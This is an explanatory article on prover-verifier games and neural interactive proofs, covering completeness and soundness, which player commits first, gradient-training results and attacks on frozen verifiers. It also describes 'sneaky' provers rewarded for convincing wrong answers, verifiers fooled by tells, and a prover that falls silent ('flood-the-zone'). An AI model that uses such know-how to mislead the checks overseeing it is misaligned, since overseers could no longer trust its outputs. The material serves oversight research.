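# Prover-verifier games and neural interactive proofs: training a verifier to check an untrusted prover

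## Interactive proofs and games between learners

In an interactive proof, a program with limited resources, the verifier, checks a claim made by a far more powerful program, the prover, which it has no reason to trust. The two exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. Complexity theorists have studied these procedures since 1985. Since 2021, machine-learning researchers have studied a looser version in which neural networks play the two parts in a game. The game rewards the verifier for reaching the right answer and the prover for persuading the verifier, and the researchers test whether this produces a reliable way of checking claims. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) named these prover-verifier games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) generalised the game in *Neural Interactive Proofs* and called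 the learned procedures neural interactive proofs.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's running example, a strong model writes code to meet a request in ordinary language, and a weaker model that people trust has to decide whether the code does what the request asks. The weaker model could not have written the code, and the request is too loose to turn into a specification that standard formal verification tools can use. Nobody has designed a protocol by hand for questioning the strong model in this situation, so the hope is that the weaker model can learn to do it. The older theory of interactive proofs supplies the vocabulary for this work and the standard it has to meet.

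### Completeness, soundness and validity

An interactive proof concerns a yes-or-no question about some set of inputs, and the prover always claims that the answer is yes. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the prover unlimited computing power but requires the verifier to finish in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of the input's length bounds its number of steps. Polynomial time is the theorist's usual stand-in for "feasible". Both the prover and the verifier may toss coins.

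Completeness means that for every true claim, some prover can get the verifier to accept. The completeness error c is the highest probability, over all true claims, that the prover fails to do so. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim, except by luck, since the verifier uses random coin flips. The soundness error s is the highest probability that this happens, over all false claims and all provers. A prover and verifier form a valid proof system if c + s < 1.

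That threshold is the right one, even though it looks lax, because any verifier that ignores both the claim and the messages has c + s = 1. A verifier that accepts everything has c = 0 and s = 1, and one that decides by tossing a coin has a half for each. When the sum is below 1, the verifier accepts every true claim, given a good prover, more often than it accepts any false one. Repetition can widen this gap, but if the gap shrinks too fast as inputs grow, the repetitions take too long. In their textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) set both errors at one third and note that repeating the protocol and taking the majority answer pushes them arbitrarily close to zero.

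Completeness requires only one good prover, whereas soundness must hold against every prover, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues could say that the verifier need not know or trust the program it interacts with. It only has to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. The definition is also asymmetric in that no prover has to convince the verifier that a false claim is false.

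### Two graphs and a hidden coin

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is easy for a powerful prover, which can write down the renumbering for the verifier to check. Proving that they are not is another matter, since every possible renumbering has to fail, and nobody knows a form of short written proof that covers all pairs. A conversation gets round the difficulty, as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed. One round goes like this:

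1. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs and keeps the result to itself.
2. It renumbers the vertices of that graph at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier started from.
4. The verifier accepts the round if the reply matches the coin.

Suppose the verifier shuffles either a path or a star with three arms, each with four vertices and three edges. Only the star has a vertex with three edges, and shuffling doesn't change that. The prover therefore answers correctly every time, so the completeness error is zero.

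If the prover is lying, the two graphs are the same path with different numbering, say 1–2–3–4 and 1–3–2–4. There are 12 differently numbered paths on four vertices, and the shuffle produces each with equal probability whichever graph the verifier started with. The shuffled graph therefore gives no information about the verifier's coin flip, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and it is right half the time. Over ten rounds, with a new coin flip each round, its chance of passing is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. In Goldreich and colleagues' protocol, the verifier sends all m shuffled graphs in one message, and a cheating prover's chance of passing is likewise at most 2<sup>−m</sup>.

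The verifier could have settled the question alone when the graphs had only four vertices. No known polynomial-time method always works for large graphs, but the protocol still only requires the verifier to do a shuffle and a comparison.

This works only if the coin stays hidden from the prover. A prover that could see it would answer correctly for any pair of graphs, raising the soundness error to 1. Arora and Barak prove that interaction with a deterministic verifier, which flips no coins, adds nothing to a written proof, because the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand. Requiring a soundness error of exactly zero has the same effect, so the verifier must accept a small risk of being wrong to gain power from interaction.

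The verifier's coins don't have to be secret, but making them public requires a different protocol. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any interactive proof with hidden coins has a public-coin counterpart with at most two more messages. For two graphs without symmetries, the set of graphs reachable by renumbering the vertices of either one is twice as large when the two are not isomorphic, so the prover can show they differ by showing that the set is large. The verifier announces a random hash function, which maps each graph to a short code, and a random target code. The prover must then produce a graph in the set with that code. It succeeds noticeably more often when the set is larger, and repeating the test makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

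### What a polynomial-time verifier can check

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the help that a polynomial-time verifier needs in order to check a "yes".

| The verifier gets | Class | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| One message and one deterministic check | NP | Claims with a short certificate, such as "these graphs are isomorphic" |
| One message, then its own coin tosses | MA | Claims with a short certificate that a randomised check can test with small error |
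| A dialogue with one prover, plus coins | IP, equal to PSPACE | Anything a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs |
| Several provers that cannot communicate, plus coins | NEXP | Claims whose certificates may be exponentially long |

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur, the wizard with boundless powers and the king who tosses coins to check up on him.

Showing that IP is contained in PSPACE is straightforward. Given any verifier, a machine with polynomial memory can work through the possible conversations and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing it. The converse, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, came as a surprise. Shamir (1992) proved it in *IP = PSPACE*, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. One consequence is that a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a logical formula has no satisfying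 assignment, even though nobody expects such claims to have short certificates in general.

The last row comes from Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, which shows that two provers are enough. A single prover can tailor later answers to earlier questions. With two provers, the verifier can put all its questions to one, then put one of those questions, chosen at random, to the other, which has not heard the rest. If the first prover makes up answers as it goes, the two may give different answers to the shared question. The provers therefore have to answer as if from a single fixed document, which is far too long for the verifier to read but in which it can look up a few passages.

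NEXP is provably larger than NP, so a verifier that uses randomness and questions several provers can check more problems than one that reads a written certificate. Almost everyone believes that questioning a single prover also has an advantage over a certificate, but nobody has proved it, because it remains open whether PSPACE is even larger than P, the class of problems a computer can solve unaided in polynomial time.

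Hammond and Adam-Day rank learned games by the same complexity classes. They place the game of Anil and colleagues, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, at NP, and their own dialogue at PSPACE. This ranking describes what ideal players could do under the rules. It doesn't show how much of that a network of a given size could achieve with a given amount of training data, and Hammond and Adam-Day list such results among those still missing.

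### Who commits first

When both parties are learners, each has its own objective and adjusts to the other, so their interaction is a game. A strategy is a complete way of behaving, such as a setting of a network's weights. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating the follower's best reply, and the follower then plays that reply. Let L(v, p) be the verifier's loss when it plays v and the prover plays p. At a Nash equilibrium, v minimises L(v, p) with p held fixed. When the verifier leads, v minimises L(v, p(v)), where p(v) is the prover's best reply to v.

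A small example shows that the difference matters. Suppose that 60 of every 100 claims are true and that the verifier cannot tell which without help. The verifier can either check each message and accept only valid proofs, or accept everything. The prover can either send valid proofs for the true claims, or send filler for every claim. In each cell below, the first number is how many claims the verifier judges correctly, and the second is how many it accepts. The prover's reward depends only on the second number.

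| | Prover sends proofs | Prover sends filler |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | 100, 60 | 40, 0 |
| Verifier accepts everything | 60, 100 | 60, 100 |

This table has two Nash equilibria. In the first, the verifier checks and the prover supplies proofs. The verifier would drop from 100 to 60 if it stopped checking, and the prover would drop from 60 to 0 if it switched to filler. In the second, the verifier accepts everything and the prover supplies filler. If the verifier began to check, it would find no proofs, reject every claim and fall to 40. The prover can't gain by switching to proofs because all its claims are already accepted. Two learners that reach this second equilibrium have no incentive to leave it, although the verifier does no better than it would without the prover.

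The bad outcome disappears if the verifier commits to a strategy first. If it commits to checking, the prover's best reply is to send proofs, and the verifier scores 100; committing to accept everything would give it 60. If the prover commits first, with the same payoffs, it will choose filler. The verifier's best reply is then to accept everything, which gives the prover 100 acceptances, compared with the 60 it would get by committing to proofs. Anil and colleagues found that their own game goes wrong in a similar way when the prover commits first.

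Having the verifier lead also suits soundness, which is a property of one fixed verifier facing every possible prover. The verifier must choose its strategy knowing that the prover will then look for the best way to exploit it. When several replies are equally good for the prover, Hammond and Adam-Day's definition makes the verifier plan for the one that hurts the verifier most, a cautious assumption that safety arguments need.

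### When both parties are networks

In the graph protocol, a person designed the verifier's questions and proved in a few lines that they work. A learned verifier has to work out what to ask and when to accept the prover's claim from inputs labelled with the correct yes or no. What it learns must then carry over to inputs whose correct answer isn't already known. Soundness concerns every false claim, but ordinary training minimises the average error over a sample, so a verifier can have a low average error and still accept a particular false claim every time.

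A learned protocol also depends on training for its soundness, whereas the hand-made graph protocol is proved sound. Suppose a learned verifier for the graph protocol fails to shuffle the graph in one round out of five. Against a prover that guesses blindly, the flaw doesn't show, and a false claim still gets through ten rounds 1 time in 1,024. But a prover that recognises the unshuffled graph whenever it appears, and guesses in the other rounds, is right about 60% of the time per round on large graphs. It gets through ten rounds about once in 165 tries. Training corrects the flaw only if some prover finds and exploits it.

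In practice, "any prover" in the definition therefore means any prover that the training or a later test could find. Anil and colleagues do not treat high accuracy during training as evidence of soundness, because the verifier may only have learned to spot a giveaway in its partner's messages. They therefore freeze the verifier and keep optimising the prover, or the messages themselves, to fool it. If the verifier is not fooled, that is evidence of soundness, but only as strong as the search was. They say there might be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

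Cryptographers also use a weaker notion of soundness, but theirs is backed by a theorem. An "argument", as Goldreich and colleagues describe it, is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, so cheating is infeasible rather than impossible. The theorem covers every prover within that limit, typically under an explicit assumption such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Failed attacks on a trained verifier show only that it withstood those particular attacks. Hammond and Adam-Day write in their ethics statement that their methods lack the strength of the complexity results behind them and should not, in their current form, count as guaranteeing safety. They also worry that the training rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one, and that a model that gets good at this might use the skill on people.

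## The first prover-verifier game: who commits first

In the game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, the prover reads the input and sends one message. The verifier then reads the input and the message and answers yes or no. Anil and colleagues asked which versions of this game have equilibria that amount to a reliable checking procedure. The answer depends on who commits to a strategy first and whether the players have seen the input by then. Of the eight possible orders of play, only two guarantee a reliable verifier at equilibrium.

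### One message and two losses

Subset sum, one of the problems they mention, shows how a single message can prove an answer. The task is to decide whether some selection from a list of numbers, such as 5, 8, 14 and 21, adds up to a target, such as 27. Searching through the selections takes too long when the list has hundreds of numbers, but checking a proposed selection only requires adding it up. Here the prover can send "5, 8, 14", and the verifier can confirm that the sum is 27. If the target is 28, no selection works, so a verifier that adds correctly will reject every message.

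In the general setup, each input x has a correct answer f(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover's strategy p turns each input into a message. The verifier's strategy v takes the input and the message and gives a probability that the answer is yes. For their proofs, Anil and colleagues build v from base verifiers, rules that always output yes or no, and let the verifier mix them in any proportions. For example, if v puts a weight of 0.9 on a rule that outputs yes for a certain input and message, and 0.1 on a rule that outputs no, it gives a probability of 0.9.

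Each player has a log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to that player's target answer. The target is the correct answer for the verifier and always "yes" for the prover.

| Correct answer | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −log v | −log v |
| No | −log(1 − v) | −log v |

Each player tries to minimise its average loss over the inputs. A log loss is 0 when the probability is 1 and about 0.69 (ln 2) when it is 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

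On a yes-instance, the prover and verifier have the same loss, so both do best when the prover sends a proof that the verifier can recognise. On a no-instance, anything that lowers the prover's loss raises the verifier's, so the prover does best by sending the message that the verifier is most likely to accept by mistake. For a target of 28, it could send "8, 21", which a verifier with imprecise arithmetic might accept. The yes-instances therefore push the pair towards completeness, and the no-instances push the verifier towards soundness. If the prover were instead rewarded for the correct answer on every input, the two losses would always agree, and the verifier would never receive a message chosen to mislead it.

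A single message limits the game to problems in NP. Anil and colleagues suggest getting around this limit by having the message encode the weights of a network that answers the verifier's questions, so that the verifier could hold a dialogue with that network. The network could only answer questions that a network small enough to send can handle.

### Eight orders of play

A player commits by fixing the weights of its network. The instance, an input with its correct answer, can arrive before or after the players commit, which gives two possible orders if they commit at the same time. If they commit in turn, the instance can also arrive between the two commitments, which gives three orders with the prover first and three with the verifier first.

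The table lists the conclusions of Anil and colleagues. "Necessary" means every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, so players who have found such a protocol have no reason to deviate from it. "Sufficient" means every equilibrium is complete and sound, so finding any equilibrium is enough.

| Order of events | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
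| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players together, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |

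The last four fail because the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the instance. It can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that instance, and get zero loss whatever message the prover sends. That strategy is useless on the next input.

The "no" under "necessary" is harder to justify for these four. A proper checker also has zero loss on that instance, so it ties with the trivial verifier and can't reduce its loss by changing either. The "no" would follow if each game had only one equilibrium, which a footnote in the paper assumes "for simplicity". But that assumption can't hold for the simultaneous game in the third row, which fails because it has a bad equilibrium alongside the good one.

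### The verifier commits first

The positive results all assume that at least one base verifier, v\*, has zero completeness error and zero soundness error. Anil and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that, under this assumption, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols if the verifier commits before it sees the instance and before the prover chooses anything.

Suppose first that the players already have such a protocol. The verifier puts all its weight on v\*, and the prover sends a valid proof whenever there is one. The verifier's loss is zero, so it can't do better. The prover can't either, because the verifier already accepts every yes-instance and no message would make it accept a no-instance. The protocol is therefore an equilibrium.

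Now suppose the verifier gives some weight to a faulty rule, such as one that accepts any selection whose sum is within 1 of the target. For the target of 28, the prover can send "8, 21", which sums to 29. If the faulty rule has a weight of 0.1, the verifier gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.9, and its loss on that input is 0.105. A rule that rejected some true claim whatever the message would also increase its loss. In both cases the average loss is above zero. If the verifier had committed to v\*, the prover would have responded with valid proofs and the average loss would have been zero. A leader takes that response into account, so it never chooses a faulty mixture at equilibrium.

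The two successful orders differ in how closely the prover can fit its message to the input. A prover that commits before the input appears needs one policy for all inputs, while one that sees the input first can search for the best message for that input alone. This difference hardly matters for a prover that can use any function from inputs to messages, since its best policy already gives the best message for each input, but it could matter a good deal for a network of limited size.

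When both players commit at once, the first half of the argument still works, so every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 3). The second half fails because it relies on the prover reacting to a change in the verifier, and the test for a Nash equilibrium changes one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. The coordination problem is therefore that the players can get stuck in the deadlock from the earlier table of accepted claims, where the prover sends filler and the verifier ignores it.

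The two theorems imply that every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Anil and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium in their experiments, because finding one takes less computation, and then test whether it is also verifier-leading.

### Why a prover that commits first says nothing

Theorem 1 covers games in which the prover leads, and a toy problem is enough to prove it. The input is a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is that bit. The prover can either send the bit or always send 2. The verifier sees only the message and can randomize among accepting only message 1, rejecting everything and accepting everything.

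| Prover commits to | Verifier's best reply | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the bit | Accept only message 1 | 0 | ½(−log 0) + ½(−log 1) = ∞ |
| Always sending 2 | Half "reject everything", half "accept everything" | log 2 | log 2 |

If the prover sends the bit, the verifier can reject with certainty whenever the bit is 0, which makes the prover's loss on those inputs infinite. If the prover withholds the bit, its loss is only log 2, or about 0.69 (1 in the paper, which uses base-2 logarithms). The prover therefore withholds it, and the verifier has to guess. Anil and colleagues call this failure flood-the-zone, after the disinformation tactic of polluting the news so thoroughly that people cannot tell what is true.

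The prover would choose silence even without the infinite loss. A verifier that responds optimally to the prover's policy reports the true probability of a yes given each message. The prover can therefore make some messages more convincing only by making others less so. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economics paper about senders who commit in advance to what they will reveal, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain that Bayes's law fixes the average of the receiver's beliefs but does not otherwise constrain them.

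If half the inputs are yes-instances, the prover can leave the verifier's belief at 0.5 every time, or move it to 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The prover's average loss is 0.69 in the first case and 1.20 in the second, because the loss rises much more between 0.5 and 0.1 than it falls between 0.5 and 0.9. The same holds for any spread of beliefs, since −log is convex, so the prover does best when its messages never change the verifier's belief. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, reach the same conclusion about a politician who wants to influence a bureaucrat. If the two start from the same beliefs and the politician's payoff is concave in those beliefs, she cannot benefit from any experiment she designs.

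With a different payoff, silence may no longer be the best choice. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge wants to reach the right verdict, while a prosecutor scores 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the prosecutor reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone. But suppose the prosecutor commits to an investigation that reports "guilty" for all the guilty and for 3 in 7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it reports "guilty" for 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. A "guilty" report is then right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 people, half of them wrongly. A prover that committed first and had this kind of payoff would mix valid and invalid proofs in the same way. The verifier would learn something from them, but the protocol would still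 be unsound.

The toy problem also shows that the coordination problem is less stable than it looks. Suppose the prover always sends 2 and the verifier splits its weight evenly between rejecting and accepting everything. The verifier can move a weight of 0.1 from "reject everything" to "accept only message 1" without changing its loss, because both rules reject message 2. Message 1 now has a 0.6 chance of acceptance, while the other two still have 0.5. If the prover starts sending the bit, its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, and the verifier can then learn from the messages. Small changes like this could let gradient descent escape the problem, but the example doesn't show that it will.

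### When every reply costs the prover the same

Infinite losses are also a problem in the verifier-leading game. In the toy problem, the verifier could lead and commit to the right rule, accepting only message 1. If the prover then sends the bit, its average loss is infinite, because the verifier rejects with certainty when the bit is 0. Its average loss is also infinite if it always sends 2. The proof of Theorem 2 relies on the prover responding with valid proofs, but when the prover must choose one policy for all inputs, sending valid proofs doesn't lower its average loss.

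The result then depends on how the prover breaks ties, and neither obvious rule makes the whole theorem hold. Suppose the prover breaks ties in the verifier's favour, and the verifier accepts a bad proof of one false claim but rejects a second false claim whatever the message. The second claim already makes the prover's average loss infinite, so sending the bad proof of the first would not reduce it. The prover therefore doesn't send that proof, the verifier has zero loss, and an unsound verifier counts as an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the verifier must plan for the most harmful of the tied replies, as Hammond and Adam-Day's definition requires. Then even v\* looks like a bad choice, because withholding every proof does not increase the prover's loss.

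The problem disappears if the prover sees the instance before choosing its message. The prover can then minimize its loss on each input separately, and on a yes-instance a valid proof cuts that loss from infinity to zero. The order "verifier, instance, prover" is therefore the safer of the two that the theorem supports.

Another remedy is for the verifier to keep its probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. In the toy problem, it could assign yes a probability of 99% after message 1 and 1% after any other message. The prover's loss is then 2.31 if it sends the bit and 4.61 if it stays silent, so it sends the bit, and the verifier's loss is only 0.01. But the verifier can always reduce its loss slightly by moving the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, and the tie returns if they reach those values. Under the cautious rule for ties, the game therefore has no exact equilibrium, only ever closer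 approximations.

Rewards that stay finite also solve the problem. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the game to language models that solve school maths problems and proves its own version of Theorem 2. The prover plays either a helpful role, which rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, which rewards incorrect solutions that convince it. The proof requires only that a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, a more convincing one earns more. Because the rewards are finite, an input on which the prover can't succeed doesn't cancel out its gains on the others.

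*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends the proof to a game in which one model solves the problem, perhaps wrongly, and another rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. The verifier commits first in this game too.

### What the theorem takes for granted

All of these versions require an error-free checker to be available. The argument that a faulty verifier would switch to something better depends on something better being available, and Kim and Lee likewise start from the fact that a perfect classifier would have zero loss. The assumption is harmless for subset sum, since a small circuit can easily add up a few numbers. But nobody knows whether a small network could check without error that a program satisfies a loosely worded request.

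If the best available verifier sometimes errs, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day later showed this with a four-input counterexample. Requiring zero soundness error would also limit the verifier to problems in NP, even if the conversation were longer.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) gives evidence that language models used as verifiers fall well short of this standard. It used ready-made models as both prover and verifier. A verifier working near the limit of its own knowledge may reject good arguments and miss the flaws in bad ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, the gap in accuracy between the answers the verifier accepted and those it rejected collapsed, and its verdicts were close to chance. These models weren't trained for the game, so some setting of their weights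 might still work, but the result makes it hard to assume that a perfect setting exists.

The theorem also permits a verifier that does not need the prover. The definition used by Anil and colleagues allows the base verifiers to include one that computes f(x) directly, which could ignore the prover's message and still count as complete and sound. Hammond and Adam-Day's general definition of a prover-verifier game rules this out by requiring that the verifier cannot solve the problem alone.

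The proof also leaves open how close to equilibrium the players have to be. It compares a loss of exactly zero with any loss above zero, but real training stops somewhere above zero. Suppose the verifier's average loss is δ and an input comes up with probability q. The loss on that input is at most δ/q, so the verifier's probability of error there is at most 1 − e<sup>−δ/q</sup>. For an average loss of 0.001, this limit is about 10% on an input that comes up once in a hundred times. On an input that comes up once in ten thousand times, it is 99.995%, which gives almost no protection. These figures also assume that the prover keeps its current strategy, and a better prover might cause more errors.

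Anil and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibria are hard to find and that little is known about approximate ones. They warn that a system deployed before it reaches an equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Kirchner and colleagues consider perfect completeness and soundness impractical for neural networks, so they ask for a prover that is correct with high probability and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

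Inputs with probability zero don't affect the average loss. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their proof to inputs that can occur. Anil and colleagues use a definition that requires completeness and soundness on every input, but the players' losses depend only on inputs that the distribution produces. If every list in the distribution contains only positive numbers, a verifier that ignores minus signs can have zero loss and be at an equilibrium. Given the numbers 5 and −3 and a target of 8, it would accept "5, −3" as a proof. More training on the same distribution wouldn't correct this, because the mistake never increases the verifier's loss. Hammond and Adam-Day later replaced the average with the worst-case loss, under which a single such input is enough to give the verifier a high loss.

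## Gradient training and attacks on the frozen verifier

Even if a game has a sound equilibrium, two networks trained by gradient descent may not reach it. Each small step changes a network's weights to lower its own loss against the other network's current behavior. In the simultaneous game, such steps might leave the players in the deadlock where the prover sends filler and the verifier ignores it. Anil and colleagues prove that training escapes the deadlock in one task small enough to work out by hand. They also train verifiers on two tasks and then attack the trained verifiers.

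### One bit and an erased message

The small task extends the toy problem in which the prover either reveals a bit or hides it from a verifier that sees only the message. The prover can send message 0 or 1 only when it matches the input, but can send messages 2 to K on either input. Information theorists call this a binary erasure channel, because each bit either arrives intact or gets lost. Message 1 is thus an unforgeable proof that the input is 1, and the verifier has to learn to accept only that message.

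The proof treats all the erasure messages as a single message 2, which leaves the prover with two numbers to choose. Let a be the chance that it reveals a 1, and b the chance that it reveals a 0. The verifier trains with label smoothing, which moves its targets slightly inward from 1 and 0 and so keeps every loss finite. If λ is the strength of the smoothing and q<sub>m</sub> is the probability that the verifier answers 1 after message m, its best responses are:

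- q<sub>1</sub> = (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ)
- q<sub>0</sub> = λ / (1 + 2λ)
- q<sub>2</sub> = [1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)] / [(2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ)]

Without smoothing, q<sub>2</sub> is just the share of erasures that hide a 1. The prover's loss, added up over the two inputs, is

L = −a ln q<sub>1</sub> − b ln q<sub>0</sub> − (2 − a − b) ln q<sub>2</sub>.

If the prover treats the verifier's probabilities as fixed, its loss has slope ln q<sub>2</sub> − ln q<sub>1</sub> in a and ln q<sub>2</sub> − ln q<sub>0</sub> in b. An erasure is less convincing than message 1 and more convincing than message 0, so the slope in a is negative and the slope in b is positive. Gradient descent therefore raises a and lowers b.

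Suppose a and b both start at 0.5 and λ is 0.05. The table shows the starting point, a later point and the end. The middle row is an illustration and doesn't come from a training run.

| a | b | q<sub>2</sub> | Slope for a | Slope for b | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.65 | +2.40 | 2.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | −1.95 | +1.10 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −3.04 | 0 | 3.14 |

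In every row q<sub>1</sub> is about 0.95 and q<sub>0</sub> about 0.05. At the start, the prover gains by revealing ones and hiding zeros. Erasures then hide more zeros than ones, so the verifier trusts them less, which increases the prover's gain from revealing the remaining ones. Once a reaches 1, an erasure can only mean 0. The verifier then treats it the same as message 0, so revealing zeros no longer affects the prover's payoff, and b can stop at any value below 1.

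Theorem 4 applies whenever the prover starts out sending every permitted message with positive probability. The prover ends up revealing every 1, and the verifier answers 1 with high probability only after message 1.

The last column shows that the prover does badly. Each step lowers its loss against the current verifier, but the verifier's adjustment raises it by more. If the prover had stayed silent throughout, its loss would have been 1.39.

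### A prover that anticipates the reply

When the prover commits first, each slope gains a term for how the verifier will adjust. Revealing more ones makes erasures less credible, which raises the prover's loss on every input it hides. At the starting point, this adds 0.91 to the slope for a, changing it from −0.65 to +0.26. Revealing more zeros makes erasures more credible, which subtracts 0.91 from the slope for b, reducing it from +2.40 to +1.49. Both slopes are now positive, so gradient descent lowers both a and b.

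The signs of the slopes don't depend on the numbers in the example. If x stands for (1 − b) / [1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)], the slope for a is x − ln(1 + x), which is positive for every x above zero. A similar inequality gives the sign of the slope for b. Anil and colleagues conclude in Theorem 5 that a prover that commits first ends up sending only erasures, whatever the learning rates. Gradient descent therefore leads to the flood-the-zone failure already found in the equilibrium analysis.

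Theorem 4 therefore requires a shortsighted prover. A prover that learned to predict how its messages would change the verifier's training would have a reason to withhold them.

### How narrow the convergence result is

Theorem 4 requires only "reasonable" learning rates, but its proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. This assumption lets the proof replace the verifier with its best response at every moment.

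A difference in learning speed can also determine which player effectively leads. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) studies zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It proves that if one player learns sufficiently faster than the other, training that starts near a resting point settles there only if that point is a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the slower player. By that logic, a fast verifier would make the prover the leader, and the prover would fall silent.

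The prover-verifier game isn't zero-sum, so the leader can't assume that the follower's adjustments are harmless to ignore. In a zero-sum game, a follower at its best reply can't change the shared loss by adjusting slightly, so the leader loses nothing by ignoring the adjustment. In the erasure game, the verifier's adjustment changes the prover's loss by the 0.91 that ordinary gradient descent leaves out. The good outcome therefore depends on the particular losses as well as the update speeds, and it is hard to know how far it carries over to other tasks. Methods that aim for equilibria where the verifier leads need the prover to update faster, as Hammond and Adam-Day propose.

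The task also leaves out most of the difficulty. The channel rules out false proofs, so the verifier has no calculation to get wrong. In the proof, training adjusts the players' probabilities directly, whereas changing a network's weights for one input can alter its behaviour on others. Treating the erasure messages as a single message is exact only if the prover uses them in the same proportions on both inputs, though any error from this looks harmless because message 1 remains the most convincing way to report a 1.

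### Tells

A verifier can score well in training by relying on a giveaway in the prover's messages, which Anil and colleagues call a "tell". In the erasure task, a prover might consistently send message 7 for ones and message 12 for zeros. A verifier that accepts message 7 would then be right every time, although another prover could send message 7 for a zero.

A tell stops working once the verifier is frozen and the other side tries to fool it. Anil and colleagues attack the frozen verifier in two ways:

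- **Further prover training.** The prover trains for another 500 gradient steps against a verifier that can no longer respond. Anil and colleagues found that this was enough for it to come close to converging.
- **Direct message optimisation.** The search starts from the prover's own message for an input and changes that message to raise the verifier's acceptance score. It uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the score from recent gradients and can therefore take better steps than plain gradient descent. It runs for at most 300 steps, and almost always stops earlier because it has stopped improving.

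The two attacks on the frozen verifier match the two orders of play that guarantee a sound equilibrium. Retraining the prover corresponds to a prover that commits to a strategy before it sees the instance, and optimising the message directly corresponds to a prover that sees the instance first. Direct optimisation isn't limited to messages that a prover network of a given size could produce.

### The erasure channel in practice

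In the erasure-channel experiment, Anil and colleagues used 16 messages, a prover network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and a verifier network with one. The verifier made five updates for each of the prover's. It first learned that message 0 goes with the answer 0, then arrived at the intended rule around iteration 400.

The baseline was a prover and verifier trained to collaborate fully. The prover was rewarded for the correct answer on every input, so the verifier was not trained to resist false claims.

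The adversarially trained verifier withstood both attacks perfectly, while the collaboratively trained one failed both completely. This contrast is less striking given that the task has only two inputs, so an attacker that finds one erasure message the verifier accepts can send it for every 0. The attackers must also have followed the channel's rules, because sending message 1 for a 0 would have fooled even the ideal verifier.

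Anil and colleagues trained until the frozen verifier's precision and recall reached 1. The experiment therefore shows that training can find a sound rule, but not how often it would do so if it stopped at a fixed time. Even on this task, they found a batch size of 2,000, a network width of 100 and the Adam optimiser "crucial".

### FindThePlus

The second task, FindThePlus, gives the verifier something to check. Each input is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue pixels that contains one plus sign, three pixels across. The plus is equally likely to be red or blue, and the prover always argues that it is blue. The verifier can examine only parts of the image, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look.

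The prover is a small convolutional network that sends a list of 32 numbers. The verifier has four heads, each of which converts those numbers into a position and takes an enlarged view of the image there. A linear classifier then computes the verdict by adding up the pixels of the four views with learned weights. If the plus is blue, one head consistently lands on it. If the plus is red, the prover directs the verifier to whichever patch looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejects it.

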